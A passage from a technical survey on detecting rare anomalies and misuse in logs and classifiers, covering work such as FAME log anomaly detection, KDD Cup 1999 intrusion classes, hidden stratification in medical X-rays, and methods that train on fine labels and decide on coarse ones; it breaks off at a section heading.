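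Wang and colleagues justify the immediate flagging by arguing that, if anomalies are rare, drawing $K$ anomalous lines in a row from a mostly normal template is nearly impossible. They conclude that the unlabelled lines almost surely include no normal ones, which is too strong. By the rule from the previous section, up to 3% of the template's lines could still be normal after 100 anomalous labels out of 100, just as up to 3% could be anomalous after 100 normal labels. The rule also assumes independent draws, but these are the most recent lines of a log whose alerts come in bursts. The two cases do differ in their consequences, because a few normal lines in a template full of failures lower precision only slightly, while a small share of failures in a very common template can be a large part of all failures.

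On the last 15% of BGL, FAME reached 98.2% precision and 98.1% recall with $K = 100$. This took 53,287 labels, and labelling every line in the first 85% would have taken 76 times as many. A single classifier based on BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, was trained in the same way but without the domains, and had 98% recall but only 17% precision. Its AUROC was still 95%, so it ranked lines fairly well, but no single threshold worked for all of them. Dividing the templates into domains matters more than using an LLM to do it, since grouping them by word similarity alone still gave an F1 of 0.93.

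These figures are for the best of five runs and the best of four LLM groupings. Groupings from the other three LLMs gave F1 scores of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.98. Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect results on Thunderbird, but they treat that log as a sanity check because a classifier given only template identities gets a perfect score on it.

Having an LLM read every line came close to matching FAME on BGL. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the six LLMs that Wang and colleagues tried, had perfect recall and 94% precision. They estimated that using it to read the test lines once would cost $3,349, compared with about $10 for FAME, including training.

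FAME's most useful result is that it detected most anomalies from templates that nobody had labelled. About 80% of the anomalous test lines came from templates absent from the earlier part of the log. A classifier that used only template identities had a recall of 20%, so it missed practically all of these. FAME caught 97.7% of them, mostly because their wording placed them in a domain in which every labelled line was anomalous. Merging templates into broader domains thus helped FAME recognise new members of known kinds of failure, but it doesn't help with a failure worded unlike any earlier one. FAME also can't detect when its domains are out of date, so after a major software upgrade a person has to decide whether to label new lines and rebuild the domains.

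## Network attacks grouped into broad classes

FAME's failure domains group log messages with similar wording, but intrusion datasets usually group attacks by the attacker's aim. Attacks with the same aim can leave very different records. The best-known such dataset is from KDD Cup 1999, a contest in which 24 entrants trained classifiers to separate attacks from normal network connections.

### Four classes for dozens of attack types

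MIT Lincoln Labs simulated the local network of a US Air Force base for nine weeks and launched attacks on it, according to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*. Each record in the dataset summarises one connection in 41 features, such as its duration, the number of failed logins and the number of connections to the same computer in the past two seconds. The contest grouped the attacks into four classes:

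- Denial of service (DoS) attacks stop legitimate users from reaching a machine or service, often by flooding it with traffic.
- Probing attacks scan a network for weaknesses.
- Remote-to-local (R2L) attacks give an outsider access to a machine, for example through a guessed password.
- User-to-root (U2R) attacks give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine.

The counts below are from *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris, 2008), and the winning entry's recall is from *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999).

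| Class | Training records | Test records | Test records of types absent from training | Winner's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97,278 | 60,593 | – | 99.5% |
| DoS | 391,458 | 229,853 | 6,555 (3%) | 97.1% |
| Probing | 4,107 | 4,166 | 1,789 (43%) | 83.3% |
| R2L | 1,126 | 16,189 | 10,196 (63%) | 8.4% |
| U2R | 52 | 228 | 189 (83%) | 13.2% |

The training counts are for a 10% sample that the organisers provided. Staudemeyer and Omlin (2014) report in *Extracting salient features for network intrusion detection using machine learning methods* that the full training set has 4.9 million records but the same 1,126 R2L and 52 U2R records. Entrants who used the full set would have gained only more records of the common classes.

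Of the 37 attack types in the test set, 17 do not occur in the training set: seven R2L, four DoS, four U2R and two probing. (The UCI KDD Archive gives the number of new types as 14.) The organisers warned entrants that the test set would include new types. The grouping also varies between sources, as Staudemeyer and Omlin count 158 of the 228 U2R test records as R2L.

### What the winner caught and missed

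The winning entry caught 91.8% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.55%, if any attack label counts as a detection. Most of the attacks it caught were DoS attacks, which make up 92% of the attacks in the test set. *KDD 1999 generation faults*, by Al Tobi and Duncan, reviews earlier work which found that two types of flood, smurf and neptune, account for over 71% of the KDD data. Only 77,291 of the 311,029 test records are distinct. The high DoS recall therefore comes largely from recognising the same few floods repeatedly.

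The winning entry classified 14,527 of the 16,189 R2L records as normal. These errors made up 71% of the attacks it missed and about 80% of its total penalty, because a missed R2L attack carried a higher penalty than any other error. Only nine of the 24 entries beat a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training record. That classifier labelled only 95 R2L records correctly, compared with the winner's 1,360.

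The false positive rate is also hard to apply elsewhere, because the normal traffic was synthetic and Lincoln Labs never showed that it resembled real network traffic. KDnuggets (2007) published a complaint that data-mining researchers were still using the dataset after it had lost credibility among network security researchers.

### Why R2L attacks were so hard to detect

A shortage of training examples can't be the main cause of the poor detection of R2L and U2R attacks. Mitrokotsa and colleagues trained a neural network and tested it on a version of the test set without the new attack types. It caught 24 of the 39 U2R records (62%) but only 16% of the 5,993 R2L records. When they raised the penalty for a missed attack to ten times that for a false alarm, recall rose to 82% for U2R and 30% for R2L. Although the U2R figures rest on very few records, the network did much better on that class,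 which had 52 training examples, than on R2L, which had 1,126.

The R2L class is also very mixed. It includes password guessing, attacks on a mail program and spying on a router, so some types may have too few of the 1,126 examples. The types most common in the test set may well have been scarce in training. DoS and probing attacks usually make many connections in a short time, which the dataset's two-second counts capture well. R2L and U2R attacks normally involve a single connection and are hidden in the contents of its packets, so they share no such pattern.

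In *Why machine learning algorithms fail in misuse detection on KDD intrusion detection*, Sabhnani and Serpen (2004) attributed the failure to training and test sets that represent "dissimilar target hypotheses" for R2L and U2R, meaning that a rule that identifies the class in one set does not identify it in the other. They supported this by training a decision tree with the two sets swapped, cross-validating on the merged sets, and comparing the rules that a tree learned from each original set. They concluded that no learning algorithm could be trained successfully on this data to detect either class. This conclusion seems too strong for U2R, given how many known attacks the neural network caught.

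New attack types explain much of the R2L failure. Mitrokotsa and colleagues' network caught about 1,000 R2L records whether or not the test included the 10,196 records of new types, so it caught practically none of those. But the winner would have done badly even without the new types. It flagged 1,662 R2L records as some kind of attack, which would be only 28% of the records of known types even if all 1,662 were among them.

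New types of attack do not always escape detection. The winner flagged 3,655 probing records as attacks, and these must include at least 71% of the probes of new types, even if it caught every probe of a known type. Bouzida and Cuppens point out in *Detecting Known and Novel Network Intrusions* that the new probes came from different scanning tools but used the same methods as the known ones. Their classifier, a decision tree, also recognised two kinds of attack from after 1998 as DoS: floods from the tools that attackers used against many websites in 2000, and the Slammer worm of 2003. As with FAME, the broad class helped with new members that resembled the old ones in the features the detector used.

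Bouzida and Cuppens found a further cause, unrelated to training examples. Nearly half of the R2L test records, 7,741 of them, are snmpgetattack records, in which an attacker who has guessed a router's password monitors the router remotely. This traffic looks just like an administrator's in the 41 features. Al Tobi and Duncan cite a count of 8,054 normal connections identical to snmpgetattack records. The related snmpguess attack tries one password after another, but the dataset has no feature that records wrong passwords for this protocol.

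To show how serious this was, Bouzida and Cuppens trained their decision tree on the test set and then scored it on the same records. It still recognised only 63% of R2L attacks and missed 5,562 of the 7,741 snmpgetattack records. Training and scoring on the training set gave 99.99% accuracy. More examples or a finer label would not help a detector tell identical records apart. It would need other inputs, such as the password attempts or the address of the computer that sent the request.

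They also changed the decision tree to label a record "new", instead of normal, if it matched none of the learned rules. The share of U2R attacks that passed as normal fell from 83% to 22%, while R2L detection hardly changed. Many of the new U2R attacks were evidently unusual enough to detect without training examples, and the standard tree missed them only because it defaulted to normal.

### What merging does to the scores

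The winner's mean recall per class rises from 60.3% with five classes (normal and the four kinds of attack) to 95.6% when the attacks are merged into one class. Merging classes after a test changes no predictions, so the increase comes entirely from the merging.

Some of the rise comes from 1,844 attacks that the winner had put in the wrong attack class, which now count as correct. If those attacks counted as correct but the five classes kept their equal weight, the mean would rise only to 64.3%. The remaining 31 points come from the averaging. R2L and U2R together determined two fifths of the five-class mean, but they make up under 7% of the merged attack class, so failing on them barely lowers its recall. Accuracy, which weights every record equally, rises only from 92.7% to 93.3%, entirely because the 1,844 attacks now count as correct. The detector still misses the same 14,527 R2L attacks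 after the classes are merged.

A newer dataset, CICIoT2023, has 46.7 million records from a network of 105 internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. In *IIDS*, Narayan, Odelu and colleagues (2023) tested random forests on it at three levels of detail: 34 fine classes (33 attack types and normal traffic), 8 categories, and attack versus normal. These scores are for the basic version with all 46 features. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the classes.

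| Classes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 99.18% | 70.5% | 78.7% | 71.3% | 0.991 |
| 8 | 99.44% | 70.3% | 90.2% | 71.5% | 0.987 |
| 2 | 99.68% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 0.932 |

Errors fall from 82 per 10,000 records to 56 when attacks are grouped into categories, and to 32 when all attacks are merged into one class. If the predictions were the same at every level, the whole fall would come from no longer counting confusions between attacks as errors. Of these, 26 per 10,000 would be between attacks in the same category and 24 between attacks in different categories. A forest trained separately at each level might also have become better or worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, and the scores don't distinguish that effect from the effect of relabelling.

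Recall rises by nearly 12 points when the 34 classes are grouped into 8, but precision and F1 hardly change, probably because some categories are still rare. The largest attack type has 5,751 times as many records as the smallest, so a tiny fraction of misclassified flood traffic can outnumber the true members of a small category. Merging all attack categories into a single "attack" class removes this problem from the score, because flood traffic mistaken for another attack then counts as correct.

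Kappa falls at each step while the other scores rise or stay about the same. It measures agreement with the true labels beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_e$ is the accuracy expected from guesses that match the classifier's own class frequencies. The two-class figures imply a $p_e$ of about 95%, which means that roughly 97.6% of the records are attacks. A detector that called everything an attack would thus have an accuracy of 97.6%. Together with the mean recall, this implies that the random forest caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged about 7% of normal records, far too many for a log in which attacks are rare. The high share of attacks is a serious defect of the dataset for judging alerts, and it is easy to miss when the reported accuracy is 99.68%.

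The fine labels also show failures that don't appear in the binary score. The basic forest had an F1 of 5.6% on dictionary attacks (which try common passwords), 13.6% on browser hijacking and 0.3% on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. These types have 13,064, 5,859 and 5,245 records, so they are rare only in relative terms. Cutting the 46 features to six raised the F1 for dictionary attacks to 46%, and also balancing the classes raised it to 48%. Across all types on which the basic forest scored below 99%, the smaller feature set raised the F1 by an average of 7.0 points, while balancing alone raised it by only 0.6. The comparison doesn't test detection of new attack types, because the same 33 types occur in both the training and test data.

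### Training on some attacks and testing on others

*A False Sense of Security* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested whether detectors for industrial control systems could recognise attacks they hadn't trained on. The data came from a gas pipeline system built for security research, with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The dataset contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them from attacks, and its creators had sorted the 35 attack types into seven categories. Kus and colleagues trained a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and a BLSTM (an LSTM that reads sequences in both directions) to separate attacks from normal traffic.

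They first removed one category at a time from the training data. For the random forest, recall on malicious parameter commands, which change settings such as the target pressure, fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. For the BLSTM, recall on malicious state commands, which change the state of the pump or valve, fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Both still detected nearly all malicious function codes (commands that tell a device what operation to perform), while the SVM detected 54%. No classifier generalised best on every category. The SVM did worse than the other two on the four categories that were easiest to recognise without training on them, but 8 to 20 points better on the three hardest.

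Training on one category at a time showed which categories accounted for the successes. Malicious function codes and reconnaissance attacks both use codes that never occur in normal operation, and a random forest or BLSTM trained on either category usually caught the other. Training on either of the two categories that falsify sensor readings also helped detect the other. A random forest trained only on the simpler one caught 55.0% of the attacks in the more complex one, and adding the remaining five categories to its training data raised this only to 55.8%.

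Pooling the categories also did little to improve detection of those already in the training data. Removing one category usually left recall on the others almost unchanged, although the BLSTM lost nearly 10 points on state commands when Kus and colleagues removed the complex false readings. The SVM and BLSTM did benefit from the full mix, with lower recall on a category when trained on that category alone. The random forest's recall did not drop when it was trained this way, and its false positive rate fell from 0.2% to nearly zero. For a log with very few attacks, that reduction could justify using several specialised detectors, if together they raise no more false alerts than a single general one.

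The human categories matched these patterns poorly. Among the parameter commands, training on one attack helped the classifiers recognise another that changed the same value, but most other pairs showed no such benefit. Training on one state command barely helped with the others. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly learned signatures of known attacks rather than the normal behaviour of the pipeline. Their evidence comes from one small laboratory system, but normal traffic in such systems is unusually regular, which should have made it easier to learn. A team deciding which attacks to merge under a coarse label could first train on one type and measure recall on another, using its own data.

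Training on one attack sometimes helped detect another, but not the reverse. Three attacks in the simpler false-readings category sent random pressure values. Two sent impossible values, such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, while the third mostly stayed within the normal range. A random forest trained on the third also caught many of the cruder attacks, but one trained on the cruder attacks did not catch the third. If this holds more widely, a team that can label only a few examples of a category should start with those closest to normal behaviour.

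## What merging rare classes gains and loses in controlled experiments

A team that merges several kinds of misuse under one coarse label usually reports a single recall for all of them. That figure is the average of the subclass recalls, weighted by size:

$$r = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, r_k$$

where subclass $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ positives and recall $r_k$. Suppose a test set holds 950 positives of a common kind, of which the detector catches 95%, and 50 of a rare kind, of which it catches 20%. The merged recall is 91%. If the detector missed every rare positive, it would still be 90%, and if it caught them all, 95%. With 1,000 positives, sampling error alone moves the merged recall by almost two points either way, so a complete failure on the rare kind could easily go unnoticed. The figure also holds for only one mix of misuse. If the rare kind grew to half of all positives, the same detector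 would have a merged recall of 57.5%.

Merging gives the detector more examples of what the subclasses have in common. By the rule of thumb of ten positives per feature weight, 50 rare positives are enough to fit about five weights, while the 1,000 positives in the merged class are enough for about a hundred. If the rare subclass shares most of its features with the common one, the detector can learn to catch it almost entirely from examples of the common subclass. This seems to have happened with the new probing attacks in the KDD data.

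Merging makes a detector less likely to learn what sets the rare kind apart. A feature that only the rare kind has occurs in at most 5% of the merged positives, so learning it does little to reduce the average error that training minimises. Merging also rules out separate thresholds. Suppose missing an intrusion is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, and missing a spam message is as bad as one. Flagging is then worthwhile above a probability of about 0.1% for an intrusion and 50% for spam. If a merged detector gives a 5% probability of "misuse", the operator can't tell which threshold applies. Nobody can calculate recall on the rare kind either, unless somebody labels it separately in the test set.

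### Hidden subclasses in medical images

Medical imaging offers some of the clearest measurements of these losses, because radiologists can add fine labels to the test images after a network has learned from coarse ones. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this for three collections of X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. "Hidden stratification" is their term for unrecognised subsets within a labelled class that can affect how well a model performs.

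| Coarse label | Measure | Whole class | Subclass | Share of class | Result on subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Recall | 98.1% | Cervical fractures | 13% | 91.1% |
| | | | Subtle fractures | 6% | 90.0% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUROC | 0.91 | Hardware, such as screws | 11% | 0.98 |
| | | | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 0.87 | With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
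| | | | Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four causes of such gaps: low prevalence, inaccurate labels, subtle features and spurious correlates, which are features that accompany a condition without being part of it. Low prevalence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. Degenerative joint disease was the most common labelled subclass, but its AUROC was more than 20% below that for hardware, which is rare but easy to see. The signs of degenerative joint disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. The rarest hip fracture location had only 29 cases, but its recall of 95.7% was not significantly below the overall figure.

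The chest drains are the spurious correlate. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network had partly learned to detect patients whom doctors had already treated. It did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The same problem can arise in logs if the records of known incidents include traces of the response, such as an administrator locking the account.

Precision was 90% for cases with a drain and 60% for those without, but rarity alone could explain most of that difference. There were a quarter as many cases without a drain, so if both figures use the same negatives, precision would fall to 69% even with the same recall and false positive rate. The AUROC figures don't depend on how rare the cases are.

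Measuring these gaps required fine labels only on the test images, which is much less work than relabelling the training set, but such labels cover only the subclasses that somebody thought of. A radiologist discovered the drain problem by looking through the network's errors and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subclasses automatically, by clustering the test images according to the network's internal features and comparing the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. For bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the known subclasses.

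Later studies of medical images found such gaps in some models but not others. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that networks reading mammograms were more likely to miss abnormalities that involved architectural distortion, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. By contrast, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study on the website of the vendor harrison.ai, reports that a comprehensively trained network detected collapsed lungs about equally well in all subgroups. Its AUROC was 0.981 for the simple form, and the study treated only differences above 0.05 as clinically significant. That margin is generous, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple how often the network ranks a negative case above a positive one.

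*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting results for each subgroup with confidence intervals, which are wide when a subgroup is small.

### Finding subclasses by clustering

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned clustering into a training method, which they call GEORGE. They first train a network on the coarse labels in the usual way. They then take its internal features for each training example and cluster the examples separately within each coarse class. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so their procedure deliberately makes too many clusters and then discards the spurious ones. Finally, they train a new network to minimise the average loss on whichever cluster is currently worst:

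$$\max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} \text{loss}_i$$

where cluster $c$ has $n_c$ examples. In the example with 950 common and 50 rare positives, standard training gives the rare kind 5% of the weight among positives. Under the new objective, the rare kind gets most of the weight for as long as its average loss is the highest, whatever its size.

The tests included three image tasks in which one subclass was difficult for standard training. The first was to separate land birds from water birds, with 95% of the training images showing birds against their usual background. The second was to separate digits below 5 from the rest, after the researchers had removed 95% of the eights. The third was to recognise blond people in photos of faces, where only 6% of the blond people were men. The table gives the percentage accuracy of standard training, GEORGE, and GEORGE's worst-group training with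 the true subclass labels.

| Task | Worst subclass: standard | Worst subclass: clusters | Worst subclass: true labels | Overall: standard | Overall: clusters | Overall: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| Digits | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Faces | 41.1 | 52.4 | 85.9 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 93.6 |

The clusters helped in every task, but the true labels helped far more on birds and faces. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 90% of them, but they made up only 13% of its images. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a different network, pretrained on other images, worst-subclass accuracy on faces rose to 86.0%. The best cluster now contained 98% of the blond men, but they still made up only 15% of its images, so it isn't obvious why accuracy improved so much. Using the other network's features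 made results worse on birds, and a team without subclass labels would not know which features to choose.

GEORGE lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points. That seems a small loss for these tasks, but it could be too large for a log. If the error rate on the imaginary service's harmless sessions rose by even 0.3 points, the service would get 30,000 more false alerts a day. Sohoni and colleagues also distinguish accuracy gaps caused by imbalance, which worst-group training can close, from gaps that exist because a subclass resembles the other class.

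The clusters are also useful for measurement alone. On the faces, the standard network's accuracy was 95.7% overall but 59.1% on its worst cluster. Accuracy on the true worst subclass was even lower, at 41.1%, but a team could still have seen from the cluster figure that something was wrong.

### Balancing unknown causes of failure

Wittkopp, Wiesner and Kao (2024), in *LogRCA*, applied a similar idea to logs to find the lines that explain a known failure. Their data came from Android devices and contained 44.3 million lines and 398 failures. They assume that the lines explaining each failure appear in the three seconds before it, and they use all lines outside these windows as normal examples. Most lines inside the windows are normal too, and the model learns to give high scores to the ones that differ from the lines outside.

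Some causes of failure are common and others rare, but nobody knows in advance which failures share a cause. Wittkopp and colleagues therefore describe each window by the services that wrote to the log during it, and cluster the windows on that basis. They treat each cluster as one cause and enlarge the smaller clusters. If the smallest has $m$ lines and the largest $M$, a cluster with $s$ lines grows to

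$$\frac{M}{2} + \frac{M}{2}\cdot\frac{s-m}{M-m}$$

Clusters of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 lines would grow to 5,000, about 6,700 and 10,000. The smallest cluster's share would rise from 7% to 23%, while the most common cause would keep the largest share. The added lines are copies of existing ones, so this is a form of oversampling (Wittkopp, 2024, *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems*).

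Experts had marked the lines that explained 80 of the failures, between 3 and 50 lines for each. For 75 of these failures, the ten lines with the highest scores were all among the marked lines. Balancing did not change the average results for lists of up to 30 lines, but it improved them for longer lists. It also raised the recall of a decision tree and a random forest, but not that of a support vector machine.

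Wittkopp attributes the improvement to rare failures. But the reported results are averages over all 80 failures, so they cannot show whether results for the rare ones improved. The method also measures a cause's size by its number of log lines rather than its number of failures. The windows contained between 305 and 11,209 lines, so a cause with a single very long window could count as more common than one with 36 short windows.

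### Training on fine labels and deciding on coarse ones

A team that has fine labels can keep the classes separate when it trains the detector and merge them afterwards by adding up the predicted probabilities of all types of misuse. Suppose the detector gives a session a probability of 0.2 for each of three types of misuse and 0.4 for being harmless. "Harmless" is the most probable single label, but the total probability of misuse is 0.6, so the detector should flag the session at a threshold of 0.5. Adding the probabilities is valid only if a session can't belong to more than one type. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has separate outputs for some severe subcategories, needs another way of combining them because a text can belong to several categories at once.

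Fine probabilities also make it possible to use separate costs again. If missing a positive of type $k$ costs as much as $c_k$ false alerts, flagging is worthwhile when

$$\sum_k c_k\, p_k > p_{\text{harmless}}$$

Simple addition is the special case in which every $c_k$ is 1. If $c_k$ were 1,000 for an intrusion, a 0.2% probability of that type alone would be enough to raise an alert.

Training on fine labels changes what the detector learns as well as how it decides. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, split the training loss into two parts. If the correct type has probability $p_k$ and its coarse class has the total probability $P$, the loss is

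$$-\ln p_k = -\ln P - \ln\frac{p_k}{P}$$

The first term is the loss for the coarse task, and the second penalises confusion between types within the class. In the example above, 0.51 of the 1.61 loss comes from uncertainty about whether the session is misuse, and 1.10 comes from uncertainty about the type. The second term can lead the network to learn features that distinguish the types. It can also use up the network's capacity on distinctions that don't matter for raising an alert.

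Pirovano and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by taking eight classes from each of several image datasets and merging them into two groups of four. They trained one network on the eight fine labels and another on the two coarse ones, then compared both on the coarse task. Training on fine labels gave higher accuracy when the training set was small relative to the network. With more data or fewer neurons, training on coarse labels did better because the small networks could no longer fit all the fine distinctions.

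The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. Fine labels brought little or no benefit for groupings such as cats and dogs against cars and trucks, where a network doesn't have to distinguish cats from dogs. They helped consistently for groupings such as cats and trucks against dogs and cars, where that distinction is part of the coarse task. Pirovano and colleagues confirmed the pattern with artificial points on concentric circles that alternated between two coarse classes. When each circle was its own fine class, fine labels never made the result worse. The more the researchers mixed fine classes within a circle, the sooner the advantage disappeared as the dataset grew.

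Misuse may resemble either case. If a few features separate all misuse from harmless use, the model doesn't need to learn to tell the types apart. If each type of misuse has its own harmless lookalikes, learning the types is more likely to help. The experiments mostly used small networks and measured accuracy on fine classes of similar size, so they don't show what happens to a rare type.

### Why fine labels can teach rarer features

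Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, give a theoretical reason to expect fine-grained labels to help with unusual examples. In their model, every training example contains one feature shared across its coarse class and another specific to its subclass. With $k$ equally frequent subclasses, each subclass feature occurs in only one in $k$ examples of the coarse class. Under coarse labels, the neurons that respond to a subclass feature therefore grow about $k$ times more slowly than those that respond to the shared feature. The shared feature is soon enough to classify almost every training example, and the remaining error is then too small to drive much further learning, so the network's response to the subclass features stays weak.

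With fine labels, the common and the peculiar feature occur equally often within each class the network must predict, so it learns both at about the same speed. Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained on coarse labels keeps misclassifying a substantial share of test examples that lack the common feature, however long it trains within practical limits, while a network trained on fine labels misclassifies very few of them. A cyberattack request that avoids the usual keywords would be one such example. The theory exaggerates the effect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that the training data contain no examples of this kind.

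They first trained networks on fine labels for photographs of plants and animals, then retrained them to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Finer biological labels reduced the error up to about 1,000 subclasses, but beyond that the error rose again. Giving every photograph its own label was very harmful, and random subclasses were worse than any meaningful alternative. Clusters made automatically within each broad group worked better than clusters that ignored the groups. Fine labels therefore need to be accurate, relevant to the coarse task and supported by enough examples.

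Rare misuse often fails the last condition. In the earlier example, a team had 9,900 spam positives and a hundred others spread across a dozen serious offences, or about eight examples per offence. A detector might learn more from those examples if the team merged offences that look alike in the log but kept them separate from spam. Hong and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that all subclasses are the same size.

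### Splitting the harmless class

Negatives also form a merged class, usually the largest and most varied one. Sohoni and colleagues studied a dataset of skin lesions in which 48% of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them very easy to recognise as benign. AUROC was 0.956 on all images, 0.920 without the patch images, and 0.872 on images for which doctors had needed a biopsy. Easy negatives in a log raise AUROC in the same way, although hard negatives cause most of the false alarms.

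Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2020), in *Background Splitting*, divided the negative class to make rare positives easier to learn. They took 579,184 training photographs of 5,089 plant and animal categories, kept the labels of a few categories and merged the rest into "background". A network that already recognised 1,000 kinds of everyday object then assigned each photograph to one of those kinds. They trained a new network to predict the rare categories and, as an extra task, these automatic labels. With 100 rare categories, 98.3% of the photographs were background, but no automatic category contained more than 4.5% of them.

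Many of the automatic labels were wrong. For example, the older network labelled a group of owls as European fire salamanders. These errors did little harm because the labels only had to group similar photographs, and the new network then had to learn features that separated the groups. Mullapudi and colleagues also gave the background a fixed score instead of learning what it looks like, so the network chooses "background" when no rare category scores higher.

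The metric was mean average precision, the average AUPRC over the rare categories. "Fine-tuning" in the table means ordinary training starting from the same pretrained network.

| Rare categories per model | Background photographs | Fine-tuning | Background splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 77.95% | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| 100 | 98.30% | 38.3 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 99.83% | 9.3 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 99.98% | 10.6 | 52.9 |

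The gain was 8.9 points with 100 rare categories and 42.3 points with one. The last row covers fewer categories, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Most of the gain came from the second task. In a separate comparison with 100 categories, the second task alone added 10.0 points, the fixed background score alone added 5.1, and both together added 11.2.

Two established methods for imbalanced data, balanced sampling of categories and reweighting the loss, did worse than fine-tuning in the 100-category version, with scores of 35.5 and 24.7. Both raised recall on the rare categories slightly but produced many more false positives. This fits the earlier argument that rebalancing adds no information about the rare class, whereas the automatic labels add information about which negatives resemble each other.

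A team with a log could try the same approach by labelling harmless sessions with an existing topic classifier. The results suggest this would help most when a detector looks for one rare kind of misuse at a time. A background of 99.98% leaves about 116 positives on average, a realistic number for a team to have. But positives are then 20 times as common as misuse on the imaginary service, so the precision in these tests would not carry over.

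### When some types have only a coarse label

Labels from different sources often differ in how specific they are. Suppose one team labels sessions as "phishing" or "fake invoice", while another labels every scam as "fraud", and only the second team's data includes romance scams. After the teams combine their data, every romance scam is labeled only as "fraud".

Training on a coarse label usually means maximising the total probability of the types under it. For a romance scam, this total is the same however the detector divides it between phishing and fake invoices. Training doesn't reward leaving the type undecided, so the detector assigns the romance scam to one of those two types. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, show that the usual objective is exact only if every type within the class is equally likely to receive just the coarse label, in which case statisticians call the labels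 "coarsened at random". A type that never receives a fine label breaks this condition.

Their method, Arbor, adds an extra type that stands for "fraud of unknown type". For an example with only a coarse label, it minimises

$$-\ln\Big(p_{\text{extra}} + q\sum_k p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of known type $k$, and $q$ is an estimate of how often examples of known types receive only a coarse label. Because $q$ is below 1, the loss is lowest when the extra type takes all the probability. Examples with fine labels pull in the opposite direction, since they reward probability on the known types. If a share $c$ of the fraud cases that look like a given session have only the coarse label, the best value for the extra type is

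$$p_{\text{extra}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c-q}{1-q}\right)$$

With $q = 0.9$, the extra type gets none of the probability if 90% of similar cases lack a fine label, half if 95% do, and all of it if all do. A small error in $q$ can therefore make a known type look new. Mohammad and Younis let the true rate of missing fine labels vary between 80% and 98% across types. Arbor then gave only the broad label to 68–80% of images from the third of known classes that most often lacked fine labels, and to 7–43% of images from the third that least often lacked them.

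The tests of Arbor used photographs of cars, birds and aircraft. In each broad class, one type had no fine labels, and 90% of the images of the other types had only a broad label. Arbor correctly gave the broad label to 76–85% of images of the types without fine labels, while seven other hierarchical classifiers did so for at most 17%. On types with some fine labels, its predictions were more cautious, and it named the exact type 4.6 to 16.5 percentage points less often than the best of those classifiers.

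The advantage shrank when the labels came from real sources. On a merger of two bird datasets, Arbor recognised 94.1% of species without fine labels, compared with 93.2% for the next-best method. On photographs that originally had only genus labels, it scored 49%, compared with 56% for an older method. Arbor assumes that the chance of a coarse label depends only on the type, but people may have used genus labels because those photographs were hard to identify. Reviewers of misuse logs probably also give coarse labels to ambiguous sessions.

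Arbor only redistributes probability within a coarse class, so the extra type does not directly change the total probability of fraud or the decision to raise an alert. The extra type is useful when different types need different responses. Arbor also doesn't solve the problem of very scarce labels. Mohammad and Younis found that a type with one or two fine labels counts as known, and the classifier then confuses it with better-labelled types in the same class. Results for such a type might be better if it had no fine labels, because Arbor's extra type would then cover it.

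## New attacks in security logs, found with analysts' feedback

The methods in the last section start from labelled positives, which in a security log come from analysts who investigate alerts. Analysts can read only a tiny part of the log, and most of what they read is harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

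*AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes AI², a system that chooses what analysts should read each day. It combines anomaly detectors with a classifier that trains on the labels they give.

### From log lines to users

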